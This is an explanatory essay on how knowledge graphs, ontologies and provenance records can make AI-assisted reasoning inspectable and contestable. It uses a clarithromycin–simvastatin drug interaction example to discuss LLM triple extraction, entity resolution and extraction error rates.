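# Explicit knowledge graphs as a way to make AI-assisted reasoning inspectable and contestable

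## Knowledge graphs, ontologies and what it takes to inspect or contest a conclusion

A knowledge graph stores facts as separate statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile." Each statement is called a triple. It is also called an edge, because people usually draw the subject and object as points, called nodes, and the relation as a labelled arrow between them. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) say the definition of a knowledge graph is contentious and adopt an inclusive one, a graph of data intended to gather and convey knowledge of the real world. They trace the phrase back to at least 1972 and its present popularity to 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Some graphs are public, such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, while banks, shops and search engines keep private ones.

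Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have given the format a new use. A language model stores what it has learned from text in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can look up or delete a fact the way they can with a triple. The hope is that people could read and correct the conclusions of an AI system that reasons over triples.

### Two triples and a rule

A small case from pharmacology shows the mechanism. Clarithromycin is an antibiotic, simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and CYP3A4 is an enzyme that breaks down many drugs in the body. A graph might hold these two triples:

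- clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4
- CYP3A4 – metabolises – simvastatin

Neither triple mentions both drugs. To connect them the system needs a rule, which applies to any x, e and y:

*If x inhibits e, and e metabolises y, then x raises the level of y.*

When x is clarithromycin, e is CYP3A4 and y is simvastatin, both of the rule's conditions match triples in the graph, so it follows that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, and this becomes a new triple. Anyone who doubts it can check the two facts and the rule that produced it.

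The pharmacology is sound. Lupin's US prescribing information for simvastatin lists clarithromycin as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor and marks the combination as contraindicated, meaning doctors should not prescribe the two together. The combination can damage muscle and, in severe cases, cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. The *Clarithromycin CYP3A4 statins Decision Table*, which sets out the interaction as explicit rules for prescribers, gives the same mechanism, in which the body clears simvastatin more slowly and more of it stays in the blood.

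The decision table also shows what the toy rule leaves out. With simvastatin, the interaction matters at any dose. With atorvastatin, a related drug, the table uses a threshold of 20 mg a day, below which severe muscle damage seems unlikely. The toy rule treats these cases alike because it doesn't include the dose or the strength of the inhibitor, but a pharmacist who reads the rule can see that both are missing.

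### What an ontology adds

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines how the terms in a knowledge graph behave. Without it, a term such as "inhibits" is only a string of letters to a computer. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes an ontology as a collection of axioms in a logical language. Some axioms are general, such as "every researcher is a person with a PhD title", and others concern individuals, such as "Bob is a researcher". Axioms also specify how relations behave, for example that "collaborates with" runs in both directions and "supervised by" in only one.

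*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) defines an ontology as O = ⟨C, R, A⟩, where C is a set of classes, R a set of relations and A a set of axioms. A knowledge graph is a set of facts G ⊆ I × R × I, where I is the set of individual things, and O and G together must contain no contradiction. In the drug example, C contains the classes Drug and Enzyme, and R contains the relations "inhibits", "metabolises" and "raises the level of".

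Suppose someone mistypes a triple as "clarithromycin inhibits simvastatin", and the ontology has an axiom that whatever a drug inhibits is an enzyme. The reasoning program concludes that simvastatin is an enzyme instead of reporting an error. A contradiction appears only if simvastatin also counts as a drug and another axiom says that nothing can be both a drug and an enzyme. (That axiom works for this example but not for medicine in general, where some enzymes are used as drugs.) Tzitzikas and colleagues stress that logical consistency does not establish that a fact is correct. For example, a triple that named the wrong enzyme would pass a consistency check.

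A gap in the graph can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a doctor asks whether another antibiotic raises simvastatin levels, and the graph has no triple linking that antibiotic to CYP3A4. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the graph is false, so the answer is no; under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown. Hogan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tourist board's graph that records no flight between the Chilean cities of Viña del Mar and Arica. They favour the open-world assumption as the default for large, incomplete data, but concede that it is inconvenient for an organisation that is certain it has recorded every flight. As a compromise, they suggest declaring parts of the graph complete and applying the closed-world assumption only to those parts. That assumption also makes it possible to check for missing data, since an event without a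 start date can then count as a violation.

The choice matters for safety because a missing entry can mean either "no interaction" or "no one has looked", and the doctor cannot tell which from a list of triples. Tzitzikas and colleagues note that most knowledge graphs follow the open reading, so someone has to record explicitly what is known *not* to hold.

### Why a neural network counts as opaque

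Many later writers start from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition of opacity. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity. Each layer computes on the output of the layer before, and after many layers no single weight has a meaning that a person could state.

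A language model may well answer the simvastatin question correctly from its weights alone, using what researchers call parametric knowledge. But if the answer is wrong, there is no written line that someone can correct. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, points out that nobody can read a factory's equipment hierarchy from an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or thing. An ontology states that hierarchy explicitly, but someone has to write it. The paper estimates that this takes four to eight hours per domain, plus one to three days of research for an author new to the industry.

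Rudin gives two conditions that can each make a model a black box, and secrecy is the easier one to forget. A knowledge graph that a company won't show to anyone is a black box, even if its triples are well organized.

### Inspecting without contesting, and the reverse

A system is inspectable if a person can read its facts and steps and trace them to their sources. It is contestable if a person can challenge a fact, a rule or a weight and have the result recomputed. A system can be inspectable without being contestable, for example if a hospital displays the two triples and the rule beside every drug warning but gives the pharmacist no way to mark a triple as wrong. It can also be contestable without being inspectable, for example if the hospital refers every disputed warning to a committee that reworks the case and replies "upheld" or "withdrawn" without giving reasons.

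In 2020 the pandemic cancelled school examinations in England, and the regulator, Ofqual, oversaw a statistical model that adjusted teachers' proposed A-level grades. The method was largely public, but there was little room to challenge its results. Ofqual described the method in a 319-page technical report, which gave some but not full detail according to the education researchers at FFT Education Datalab (2020). Under the rules in Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020), a pupil could ask the school to check its submission for errors but could not appeal against the school's judgement. A school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide, for example because a single-sex school had begun to admit both sexes. *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, a commentary from the Higher Education Policy Institute, called the rules "narrow and technical". The calculated grades did not command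 public confidence, as *Grading gaps in summer 2020* records, and pupils eventually got their remedy from a change of policy that applied to everyone. Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue the grades, using the school's own assessment wherever that was higher.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) comes close to the opposite case. Loomis's presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and they put him at high risk. He argued that he could not assess the scores' accuracy because the formula was proprietary. The court upheld the sentence but cautioned judges about how they may use such scores. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the court emphasised that the score rests partly on a criminal record, which a defendant can verify and challenge.

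So Loomis could dispute an input to a calculation he could not read. That is useful because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS uses over 130 factors and people make typing errors when entering them. If each entry has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. But a defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell which errors affected the score.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need not concern the model's inner logic, and it is enough if it shows a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) likewise reports the view that people can contest decisions without fully understanding how they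 were made. With a knowledge graph, the more mechanical question is whether anything in the system changes once someone accepts the challenge. Often nothing can change, and Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, describe much of current AI as "static" because it does not let people question a decision or update it with their input.

Reading an explanation of a model's output does not reliably give a person grounds to challenge it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined common explanation techniques and found that they can at best show that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to the person's. They argue that a decision-maker should be obliged to reverse a decision if information about the person is wrong, if overlooked evidence would overturn the result, or if equally well-supported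 models disagree. In a knowledge graph, wrong information corresponds to a false triple and overlooked evidence to a missing one.

### Rudin's argument and a reply

The best-known argument for replacing opaque models with inspectable ones, instead of explaining the opaque ones afterwards, is in the same paper by Rudin. Most researchers use "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin reasons that a perfect imitation would equal the original and make it unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

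An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the simple model could have matched the scores while using different factors from COMPAS. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) supports their use, but cites experimental evidence that explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring accounts even of untrained models.

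Rudin rejects the usual justification for black boxes, that interpretable models are less accurate. She calls this trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin co-wrote, makes the proposal stricter by requiring deployers to prove that no equally good interpretable model exists.

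*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that interpretable models are also simplifications, though of the world rather than of another model. It argues that science gains real understanding from idealisations that are strictly false, and that an approximate explanation can also provide understanding if its users know where it departs from the truth. This seems right for a scientist looking for hypotheses. It is less persuasive for a defendant disputing the model that produced the score, because an explanation that departs from that model at unknown points may lead the defendant to challenge the wrong thing.

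*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that many designs their makers called inherently interpretable later turned out not to explain their outputs faithfully. Two triples and a rule avoid this problem if a program actually applies the rule, because the explanation is then the computation itself. If a language model instead reads the triples and writes an answer, someone has to test whether the triples affected the answer. Rudin's evidence does not settle that case, because it comes largely from small models on tabular data, not from systems that read and write prose.

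### Which parts are explicit and which are learned

In 2026, the field's stated aim is to build hybrid systems. Tzitzikas and colleagues, writing for the participants of a summit in Crete in November, describe ontologies and knowledge graphs as "a reliability and structure layer" within larger systems that include language models. They want people to be able to supervise, correct and override AI agents, and they want each capability to come with a statement of how much assurance it offers.

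In such a hybrid the drug warning passes through a chain of parts, and only some of them are open to reading.

| Part | In the drug example | How it works today |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A drug label | People write it |
| Extraction | A sentence becomes "clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4" | Learned, usually a language model |
| Entity resolution | A brand name and "clarithromycin" become one node | Mixed: fixed identifiers, learned matching |
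| Ontology and rules | Drug, Enzyme, the interaction rule | Explicit once written, though language models now draft some |
| Graph | The stored triples, ideally with their sources | Explicit |
| Inference | The rule yields the new triple | Explicit with a rule engine, learned if a model predicts missing triples |
| Retrieval | The system picks triples that bear on a question | Mixed: explicit queries, which a language model often writes |
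| Answer | A sentence of advice to the doctor | Learned, if a language model words it |
| Challenge | A pharmacist corrects a triple and reruns the case | Explicit for the edit and the rule, learned for any new wording |

The explicit parts are mostly in the middle of the chain. *A Task-Centric Ontology and Deterministic Domain Rules as a Verifiable Core* (2026), on AI help with chemistry problems, is named for this arrangement. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that expert systems, the rule-based programs of earlier decades, could already provide traces of their reasoning. The two ends of the chain have changed since then. *OntoLogX* (2025), for instance, used eight language models to turn entries in computer security logs into graphs that conform to an ontology, with a loop to correct bad output. All eight ran at a temperature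 of 0.7, a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, so two passes over the same log entry can yield different triples.

An error at the start of the chain can lead to a conclusion that looks sound. For example, a language model might misread a label and extract "simvastatin inhibits CYP3A4". The ontology allows this triple because its subject is a drug and its object is an enzyme. The rule then combines it with "CYP3A4 metabolises atorvastatin" and produces a warning that simvastatin raises atorvastatin levels. Each step is legible and the inference is valid. The same rule also produces the conclusion that simvastatin raises its own levels, which might make somebody suspicious. Otherwise, the mistake comes to light only if the triple carries a record of its source sentence and a person reads that sentence.

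## Turning text into triples under an ontology

Developers used to build extraction from separate programs. One found names in the text, another classified the relation between two names, and a third linked each name to a database entry. *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes such pipelines as hard to adapt to a new field and likely to pass errors from one program to the next. A language model can turn a sentence into triples in a single call. Most systems still put other steps around that call, and those steps determine much of what a person can check afterwards.

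### From a drug label to a triple

Suppose a drug label contains the sentence "Clarithromycin is a strong inhibitor of cytochrome P450 3A4", which uses the full name of CYP3A4. A typical pipeline would process it like this:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The whole label | A passage that contains the sentence |
| Finding entities | The passage | "Clarithromycin", an antibiotic; "cytochrome P450 3A4", an enzyme |
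| Proposing relations | The passage and the two names | Clarithromycin – is a strong inhibitor of – cytochrome P450 3A4 |
| Entity resolution | "cytochrome P450 3A4" here, "CYP3A4" in other passages | One node, CYP3A4 |
| Mapping to the ontology | "is a strong inhibitor of", "antibiotic" | The relation "inhibits" and the class Drug, with "strong" as an added detail |
| Attaching provenance | clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4 | The same triple, linked to its sentence, label, model and time |

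The order varies between systems, and a language model often finds the entities and relations together.

Splitting a document into passages affects how many facts reach the graph. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, used GPT-5.4 to build graphs from 20 datasheets for electronic components. When they asked the model to turn a whole datasheet into a finished graph in one step, it left out most of the specifications. These one-shot graphs held about 2,100 source-supported properties, compared with about 17,200 from a pipeline that processed each datasheet passage by passage. The pipeline also handled extraction and clean-up separately, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

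Where the text is cut into passages also matters. Qiao and Dick never split a sentence, and they keep every table whole, however long, because a cell means little without its headings. On a drug label, "20 mg" is useless if the heading that names atorvastatin is in another passage, and so is a sentence that begins "It is a strong inhibitor" if the drug's name is in the passage before. Overlapping the passages helps a little. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used passages of about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with an overlap of 100.

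### Applying the ontology before, during or after extraction

A triple can break the ontology's rules, or it can obey them and still have no support in the text. Tiwari and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a sentence about Albert Einstein's birth in Ulm and his theory of relativity, from which a model might extract "Albert Einstein – nationality – Swiss". Einstein was a Swiss citizen, but the sentence doesn't mention it, so the triple must come from the model's parametric knowledge.

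The most direct way to use an ontology is to put it in the prompt. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) describes a tool that can insert the whole ontology, including the restrictions on each relation. This makes the prompt much longer but gives the model the constraints, and worked examples bring its output closer to the ontology. Tiwari and colleagues also put the ontology in the prompt. To guard against unsupported triples, they use three different prompts and accept a triple if at least two of them produced it and both of its names occur in the text. Any other triple needs a verbatim supporting quotation or, failing that, a close match between its names and the text.

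Inserting Wikidata's whole ontology into a prompt would use a lot of tokens. *Better Later Than Sooner* (Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio, 2026) compares three ways of applying a fragment of it with 3,768 classes and 2,700 relations. One baseline puts only the relations that seem relevant to a passage into the prompt. Wikontic, an existing system, aligns each triple with the ontology during extraction, which takes several model calls per triple. The paper's own method, OAK+MEND, extracts triples freely and corrects violations of the ontology afterwards.

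OAK, the extraction half, begins with a prompt that doesn't mention the ontology. The model returns triples in its own words, with a type for each entity and any qualifiers, which are details attached to a triple, such as a date. ("Strong" in the clarithromycin sentence would be a qualifier.) A program then compares each extracted relation name r̂ with the ontology's relation names, using a similarity score φ between their embeddings. If m is the highest score, the candidates are

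C = {r : φ(r̂, r) ≥ m − 0.05}.

If C has only one member, the program takes it. Otherwise a language model picks one. The program does this once for each distinct name, so every "is a strong inhibitor of" in the collection becomes the same relation. This saves many calls to the model, but a wrong choice affects every triple that used the name.

MEND, the correction half, checks whether the subject and object of each triple belong to classes that the relation allows. "George Orwell – author – Animal Farm" fails because the subject of "author" must be a book and the object a person. Reversed triples like this were common, and the program swaps them back without using a language model. For other violations, a language model receives the source text and the reason for the failure. It can replace the relation, add a type to the subject or object, swap the two, or leave the triple unchanged if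 no correction would fit the text.

Loconte and colleagues tested the methods with two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The results below are for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Each cell gives Qwen first and GPT-OSS second. Cost is relative to Wikontic, and F1 measures word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one.

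| Use of the ontology | Valid triples | Token cost | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 79.4% / 97.9% | 0.79 / 0.53 | 55.6 / 41.8 |
| Aligning each triple (Wikontic) | 77.4% / 99.0% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 57.7 / 50.4 |
| Mapping names only (OAK) | 63.4% / 67.9% | 0.36 / 0.42 | 58.6 / 57.8 |
| Mapping, then correction (OAK+MEND) | 96.8% / 98.4% | 0.59 / 0.79 | 56.4 / 56.8 |

With Qwen, correcting triples after extraction gives by far the most consistent graph and costs less than either other method. With GPT-OSS, about 98% of triples are valid under all three methods, and putting the constraints in the prompt costs the least. But GPT-OSS extracted only 67,197 triples that way, against 112,737 with OAK+MEND, and the answers were worse. The percentage of valid triples doesn't reflect what a model left out. Qwen instead added redundant triples. For example, from one release date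 for Taylor Swift's record *Beautiful Eyes*, it produced both a "publication date" and a "commercialization date".

Correcting the triples did not improve the answers, and F1 fell by one or two points. Removing qualifiers had a larger effect, lowering the share of exactly correct answers from OAK+MEND with GPT-OSS from 46.1% to 38.5%. The graphs also did not reliably beat ordinary retrieval, which gives the model whole passages of text. On HotpotQA, ordinary retrieval scored about the same as OAK+MEND with Qwen (56.5) and far higher with GPT-OSS (72.9). On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, OAK+MEND scored higher than ordinary retrieval with Qwen (35.2 against 23.2) but lower with GPT-OSS (29.9 against 43.6). A consistent graph therefore has to be justified by other uses, such as inspection or formal queries. Loconte and colleagues found that correction made the patterns used in real Wikidata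 queries more common in the graph, but they did not answer questions by running such queries.

A correction can also hide a mistake. In the triple "clarithromycin inhibits simvastatin", the object has the wrong type, but adding the type Enzyme to simvastatin would satisfy the ontology. The language model is instructed to propose types that are plausible given the text, but nothing enforces this. The check for reversed triples can also miss errors. It works for "inhibits" because drugs and enzymes are different classes, but "raises the level of" connects one drug to another, so the triple passes in either direction.

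### When nobody has chosen the vocabulary

Loconte and colleagues used an ontology that Wikidata's volunteers had already written. In fields without one, a model can derive it from the documents. Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues use small open models to do this for industrial reports in *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026). They extract triples first, build an ontology from them, enrich it from outside sources, and then populate the final graph under it. Qiao and Dick combine the two approaches. They write a small skeleton for each category of component, and the model extends it, for example by adding a block for a particular serial port under "Peripheral".

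An induced ontology can inherit the mistakes of the triples it came from. If the first pass produced "clarithromycin inhibits simvastatin", a model summarising the triples might conclude that drugs can inhibit other drugs. The error would then count as valid, so the ontology would no longer be an independent check on the extraction.

When a model induces an ontology from text, nobody has decided which phrases name the same relation. Drug labels may use "inhibits", "blocks" and "reduces the activity of" for the same effect, and "interacts with" for something vaguer. A pharmacist writing the ontology would have to decide whether "interacts with" is enough to trigger a warning, and could be questioned about that decision later. In an induced ontology, the answer depends on how the model happened to group the phrases, and a rule written for "inhibits" misses any equivalent triple recorded under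 another name.

*HyDRA* (Kaiser, Leoveanu-Condrei and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to create the ontology instead of deriving it from documents or experts. The model plays a panel of stakeholders and drafts competency questions, which the finished graph should be able to answer. It then builds classes and relations to suit those questions. The system stores the identifier of the relevant question with each part of the ontology, so a reader can at least trace why a class exists. However, no actual user of the graph has agreed to the questions.

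Graphs built under the ontology performed poorly in a test of 143 questions about biomedical engineering. They led to correct answers on 42.0% to 61.5% of the questions, depending on the model that built them, compared with 95.1% to 97.9% for graphs built without an ontology. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this mainly to the benchmark. Most questions needed only a single triple, and extraction without an ontology stays close to the wording of the source, which in this test was the question-and-answer data itself. They expect an ontology to help with questions that chain several triples, but offer only three worked examples.

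They also noticed that when many triples broke the rules, the models tended to drop them instead of repairing them. This makes the result harder to inspect, because every remaining triple conforms and the graph contains no trace of the dropped ones.

### Why one enzyme must be one node

The drug rule works only if e stands for the same enzyme in both triples. Suppose one passage yields "clarithromycin – inhibits – cytochrome P450 3A4" and another yields "CYP3A4 – metabolises – simvastatin". Without entity resolution, the graph has two nodes for one enzyme, so the rule finds no match and the doctor gets no warning. Both triples are correct, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

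Zheng and colleagues generalize this point, arguing that without entity resolution, retrieval from a graph reduces to ordinary retrieval from text. Let the documents consist of M passages, each with its own set of triples, and let φ be the function that assigns every extracted name to a node. Without resolution, φ(e) = e, and no link connects entities from different passages, so the graph consists of M separate pieces. A search can then return only triples from individual passages that ordinary retrieval could have found anyway. Any advantage of the graph must therefore come from the connections that resolution creates.

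They call this "not a formal proof", and it depends on the strong assumption that even identical names in different passages stay separate. In practice, popular systems such as Microsoft's GraphRAG merge names that match as strings. "CYP3A4" in one passage would then connect to "CYP3A4" in another, but not to "cytochrome P450 3A4". So the proposition describes an extreme case, and real graphs lose only some of their connections. But it also overestimates the graph in one respect. Triples contain only part of what their passage did, so a search that returns isolated triples may do worse than one that returns the text.

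Entity resolution usually has three stages. *Blocking* sorts the names into groups that are likely to contain duplicates, because comparing every pair takes a lot of computation (one graph in the study had 21,131 entities, or about 223 million pairs). *Matching* compares the names within each group, typically by the similarity of their embeddings. *Merging* replaces the matched names with one node and reconnects their triples to it. Zheng and colleagues found that blocking by entity type worked best, and that merging often worked better than keeping the duplicates and linking them as synonyms.

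Their main experiment removed 40% of the entities in this way, along with triples that a language model judged unreliable. They tested four retrieval systems on four collections of documents. Another language model compared answers from the original and cleaned graphs, and rated the cleaned graph's answer better overall in 50.0% to 58.4% of comparisons. With 125 questions per collection, each judged twice, chance could move a result by about six points. Only three of the 16 combinations of system and collection exceeded 50% by more than that, although none fell below 50%. The judge also scored comprehensiveness, diversity and how well an answer helps the reader understand the topic, but not correctness.

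That matters because merging can destroy distinctions. In the computer science collection, the method merged "Naive Bayes Model" and "Support Vector Machine Model" into "Decision Tree", though these are three different techniques. In two collections, results stayed comparable to those from the original graph even with 70% of entities removed. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence that the nodes are right. If a system merged simvastatin and atorvastatin because both are statins, its answers might still read well, but the 20 mg threshold would seem to apply to both drugs.

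The same name can also refer to different things. Qiao and Dick found a datasheet that used the symbol V_DD both for a chip's operating voltage and for the maximum voltage it can survive. In their system, the model only outputs instructions to merge, rename or keep entries, and an ordinary program applies them to the stored data. A person can audit the list of instructions, and the model can't alter values by miscopying them because it doesn't copy them. Qiao and Dick inspected 50 merges by hand and found all of them sound.

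### Recording where a triple came from

A useful provenance record gives the sentence, the document, the model and its version, and the time of extraction. The model's version matters because another model may read the same sentence differently. PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised in 2013, has terms for most of this. It distinguishes entities (such as a document or a triple), activities (such as an extraction run) and agents (such as a person or a piece of software). With PROV's relations in plain English, the record for the clarithromycin triple might look like this:

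- extraction 17 – reifies – (clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4)
- extraction 17 – was derived from – section 7, sentence 3 of the label
- extraction 17 – was generated by – run 42
- run 42 – was associated with – the language model, with its version
- run 42 – ended at – 3 November 2026, 14:05

The relation "reifies" comes from RDF, the W3C's standard format for triples. Version 1.2, which became a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026, allows a triple to be the object of another triple (W3C, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, 2026). "Extraction 17" is a *reifier*, a node that stands for something connected with the triple, such as a claim that it is true. *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (KGC, 2026), a conference talk, presents this feature partly as an answer to advocates of labelled property graphs, a rival format, who have long complained that RDF lacked it.

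Under these rules, describing a triple does not assert it. The W3C's example is a graph that records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting it. Similarly, if a pharmacist challenges the clarithromycin triple, a hospital can withdraw the assertion so that the rule no longer uses it, but keep the record of how the label was interpreted. If two labels support the same triple, each can have its own reifier.

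An older method is to put all the triples from one document into a *named graph*, a set of triples with its own identifier, and attach the source to that identifier. This takes less space, but each source record covers a whole set of triples instead of one. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) also points out that RDF has no standard way to state that a graph's name represents its source, so readers from outside the organisation have to know the convention already.

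None of these formats guarantees that the source is the right one. Qiao and Dick's pipeline automatically attaches the passage it gave to the model. In their one-shot baseline, the model had to quote its own evidence, and they counted a property as unsupported if the quotation did not occur in the datasheet. By their measure, 98.8% of the pipeline's properties had support, compared with 76.1% of the baseline's. The comparison somewhat favours the pipeline, because a whole passage is more likely to contain support than a short quotation.

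In practice, many graphs have less complete records than this. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl interviewed 13 knowledge engineers and researchers for *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*. The interviewees regarded provenance as critical, but their practices were neither comprehensive nor standardised. Many also worried about the opacity of the models they used to build graphs.

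Better records would not remove that opacity. A developer can ask the model to explain each triple, but Qiao and Dick warn against treating the intermediate results a model reports within a single call as the steps it took. For example, the filter that Zheng and colleagues used to delete unreliable triples rejected one about Michael Scott, a defendant in a securities lawsuit, with the comment that Michael Scott is a character in the television series *The Office*. The prompt had not included the source passage. The comment helps a reader see that the rejection was probably a mistake, but it is also generated text and may not give the reason for the triple's low score.

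Suppose a model extracts the false triple "simvastatin inhibits CYP3A4" from the sentence "Avoid simvastatin with clarithromycin, an inhibitor of CYP3A4." If the triple's record links to that sentence, a pharmacist can spot the error and delete the triple. But the record doesn't show why the model attached "inhibitor" to the wrong drug, so the pharmacist would have to read the other source sentences to find out which ones it misread in the same way.

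## How often extracted graphs are wrong, and how to audit them

Doctors can prescribe the antibiotic azithromycin instead of clarithromycin to patients on simvastatin, because it has little effect on CYP3A4. Suppose a drug label contains "Azithromycin does not inhibit CYP3A4" and the extracting model drops the "not". The graph then contains the triple "azithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4", which the ontology allows. The drug rule combines this triple with "CYP3A4 metabolises simvastatin" and derives a warning that azithromycin raises simvastatin levels. The derivation is valid and the citation is genuine, but the triple means the opposite of the cited sentence.

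A doctor would see the mistake at once by opening the citation, but a doctor who trusts the warning has no reason to open it and may choose a worse antibiotic. How far people can rely on a readable graph therefore depends on how many wrong triples it contains and whether someone finds them before others act on them.

### Kinds of error

| Error | In the text | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A patient took clarithromycin and aspirin | clarithromycin – raises the level of – aspirin |
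| Dropped negation | Azithromycin does not inhibit CYP3A4 | azithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4 |
| Dropped condition | Avoid clarithromycin with more than 20 mg of atorvastatin a day | clarithromycin – must not be taken with – atorvastatin |
| Reversed direction | Clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin | simvastatin – raises the level of – clarithromycin |
| Over-generalisation | Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 | clarithromycin – interacts with – CYP3A4 |
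| Wrong merging | Simvastatin in one passage, atorvastatin in another | One node, "statin" |
| Omission | Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 | Nothing |

The over-generalised triple is true, but the drug rule needs "inhibits" and so produces no warning.

Researchers have published examples of most of these. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the statement that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity can become a triple saying that he did. A language model tested in *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recorded mammography as a method for diabetes because both words occurred in the same abstract. The research assistant built in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reversed a cause and its effect. It first recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media exacerbates legal barriers for transgender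 people, then changed the relation to "results from" after a further search.

Merging different entities by mistake is a particular risk when their names look alike. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5, two different climate models whose names may have very similar embeddings. The pipeline therefore compares climate model names as strings.

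Conditions are easy to lose because a triple has room only for a subject, a relation and an object. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, attach conditions to triples as qualifiers. They tested whether their graphs could support 375 factual statements drawn from the source articles. Removing the qualifiers lowered the share of supported statements from 91.4% to 82.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component they tested. Acharya and colleagues discard a triple if their ontology cannot express its condition, which replaces a misleading triple with an omission.

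Zhuang and colleagues avoid wrong relations by not extracting relations. Their graph links each name to the sentences and passages that contain it, and a language model interprets the text when someone asks a question. The drawback is that the graph has no relations, such as "inhibits", for a rule to use or a pharmacist to correct.

### What the measurements count

Most studies of extraction errors check extracted triples against the text, so they cannot find omissions. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, could find them because they compared extracted graphs with complete, labelled ones. The labelled graphs recorded club membership from 15 social registers, which are printed directories of elite families, covering Denver, 13 southern US states and Rhodesia. Cai and O'Connor combined four text-recognition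 models with seven language models from 2024, producing 28 graphs per register.

With an answer key, we can calculate precision, the share of extracted triples that are right, and recall, the share of true triples that the system extracted. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two, not the word-overlap score of the previous section.

| Study | What counts as correct | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
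| Shi and colleagues | The evidence states the triple | Not stated | 97.6% of 6,014 triples |
| Abolhasani and colleagues | The cited passage fully supports a part of the triple | People | 91.7% of parts after successful fact checks, 80.2% after failed ones |
| Acharya and colleagues | The quoted passage supports the triple | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.05% of 39,964 triples before filtering |
| Belova and colleagues, graph by Qwen3-32B | The passage supports the triple and the relation fits | Qwen3-32B | 40.2% of 515,460 triples |
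| Cai and O'Connor | The triple is in the answer key | Comparison with the key | F1 from below 0.76 to above 0.92 |

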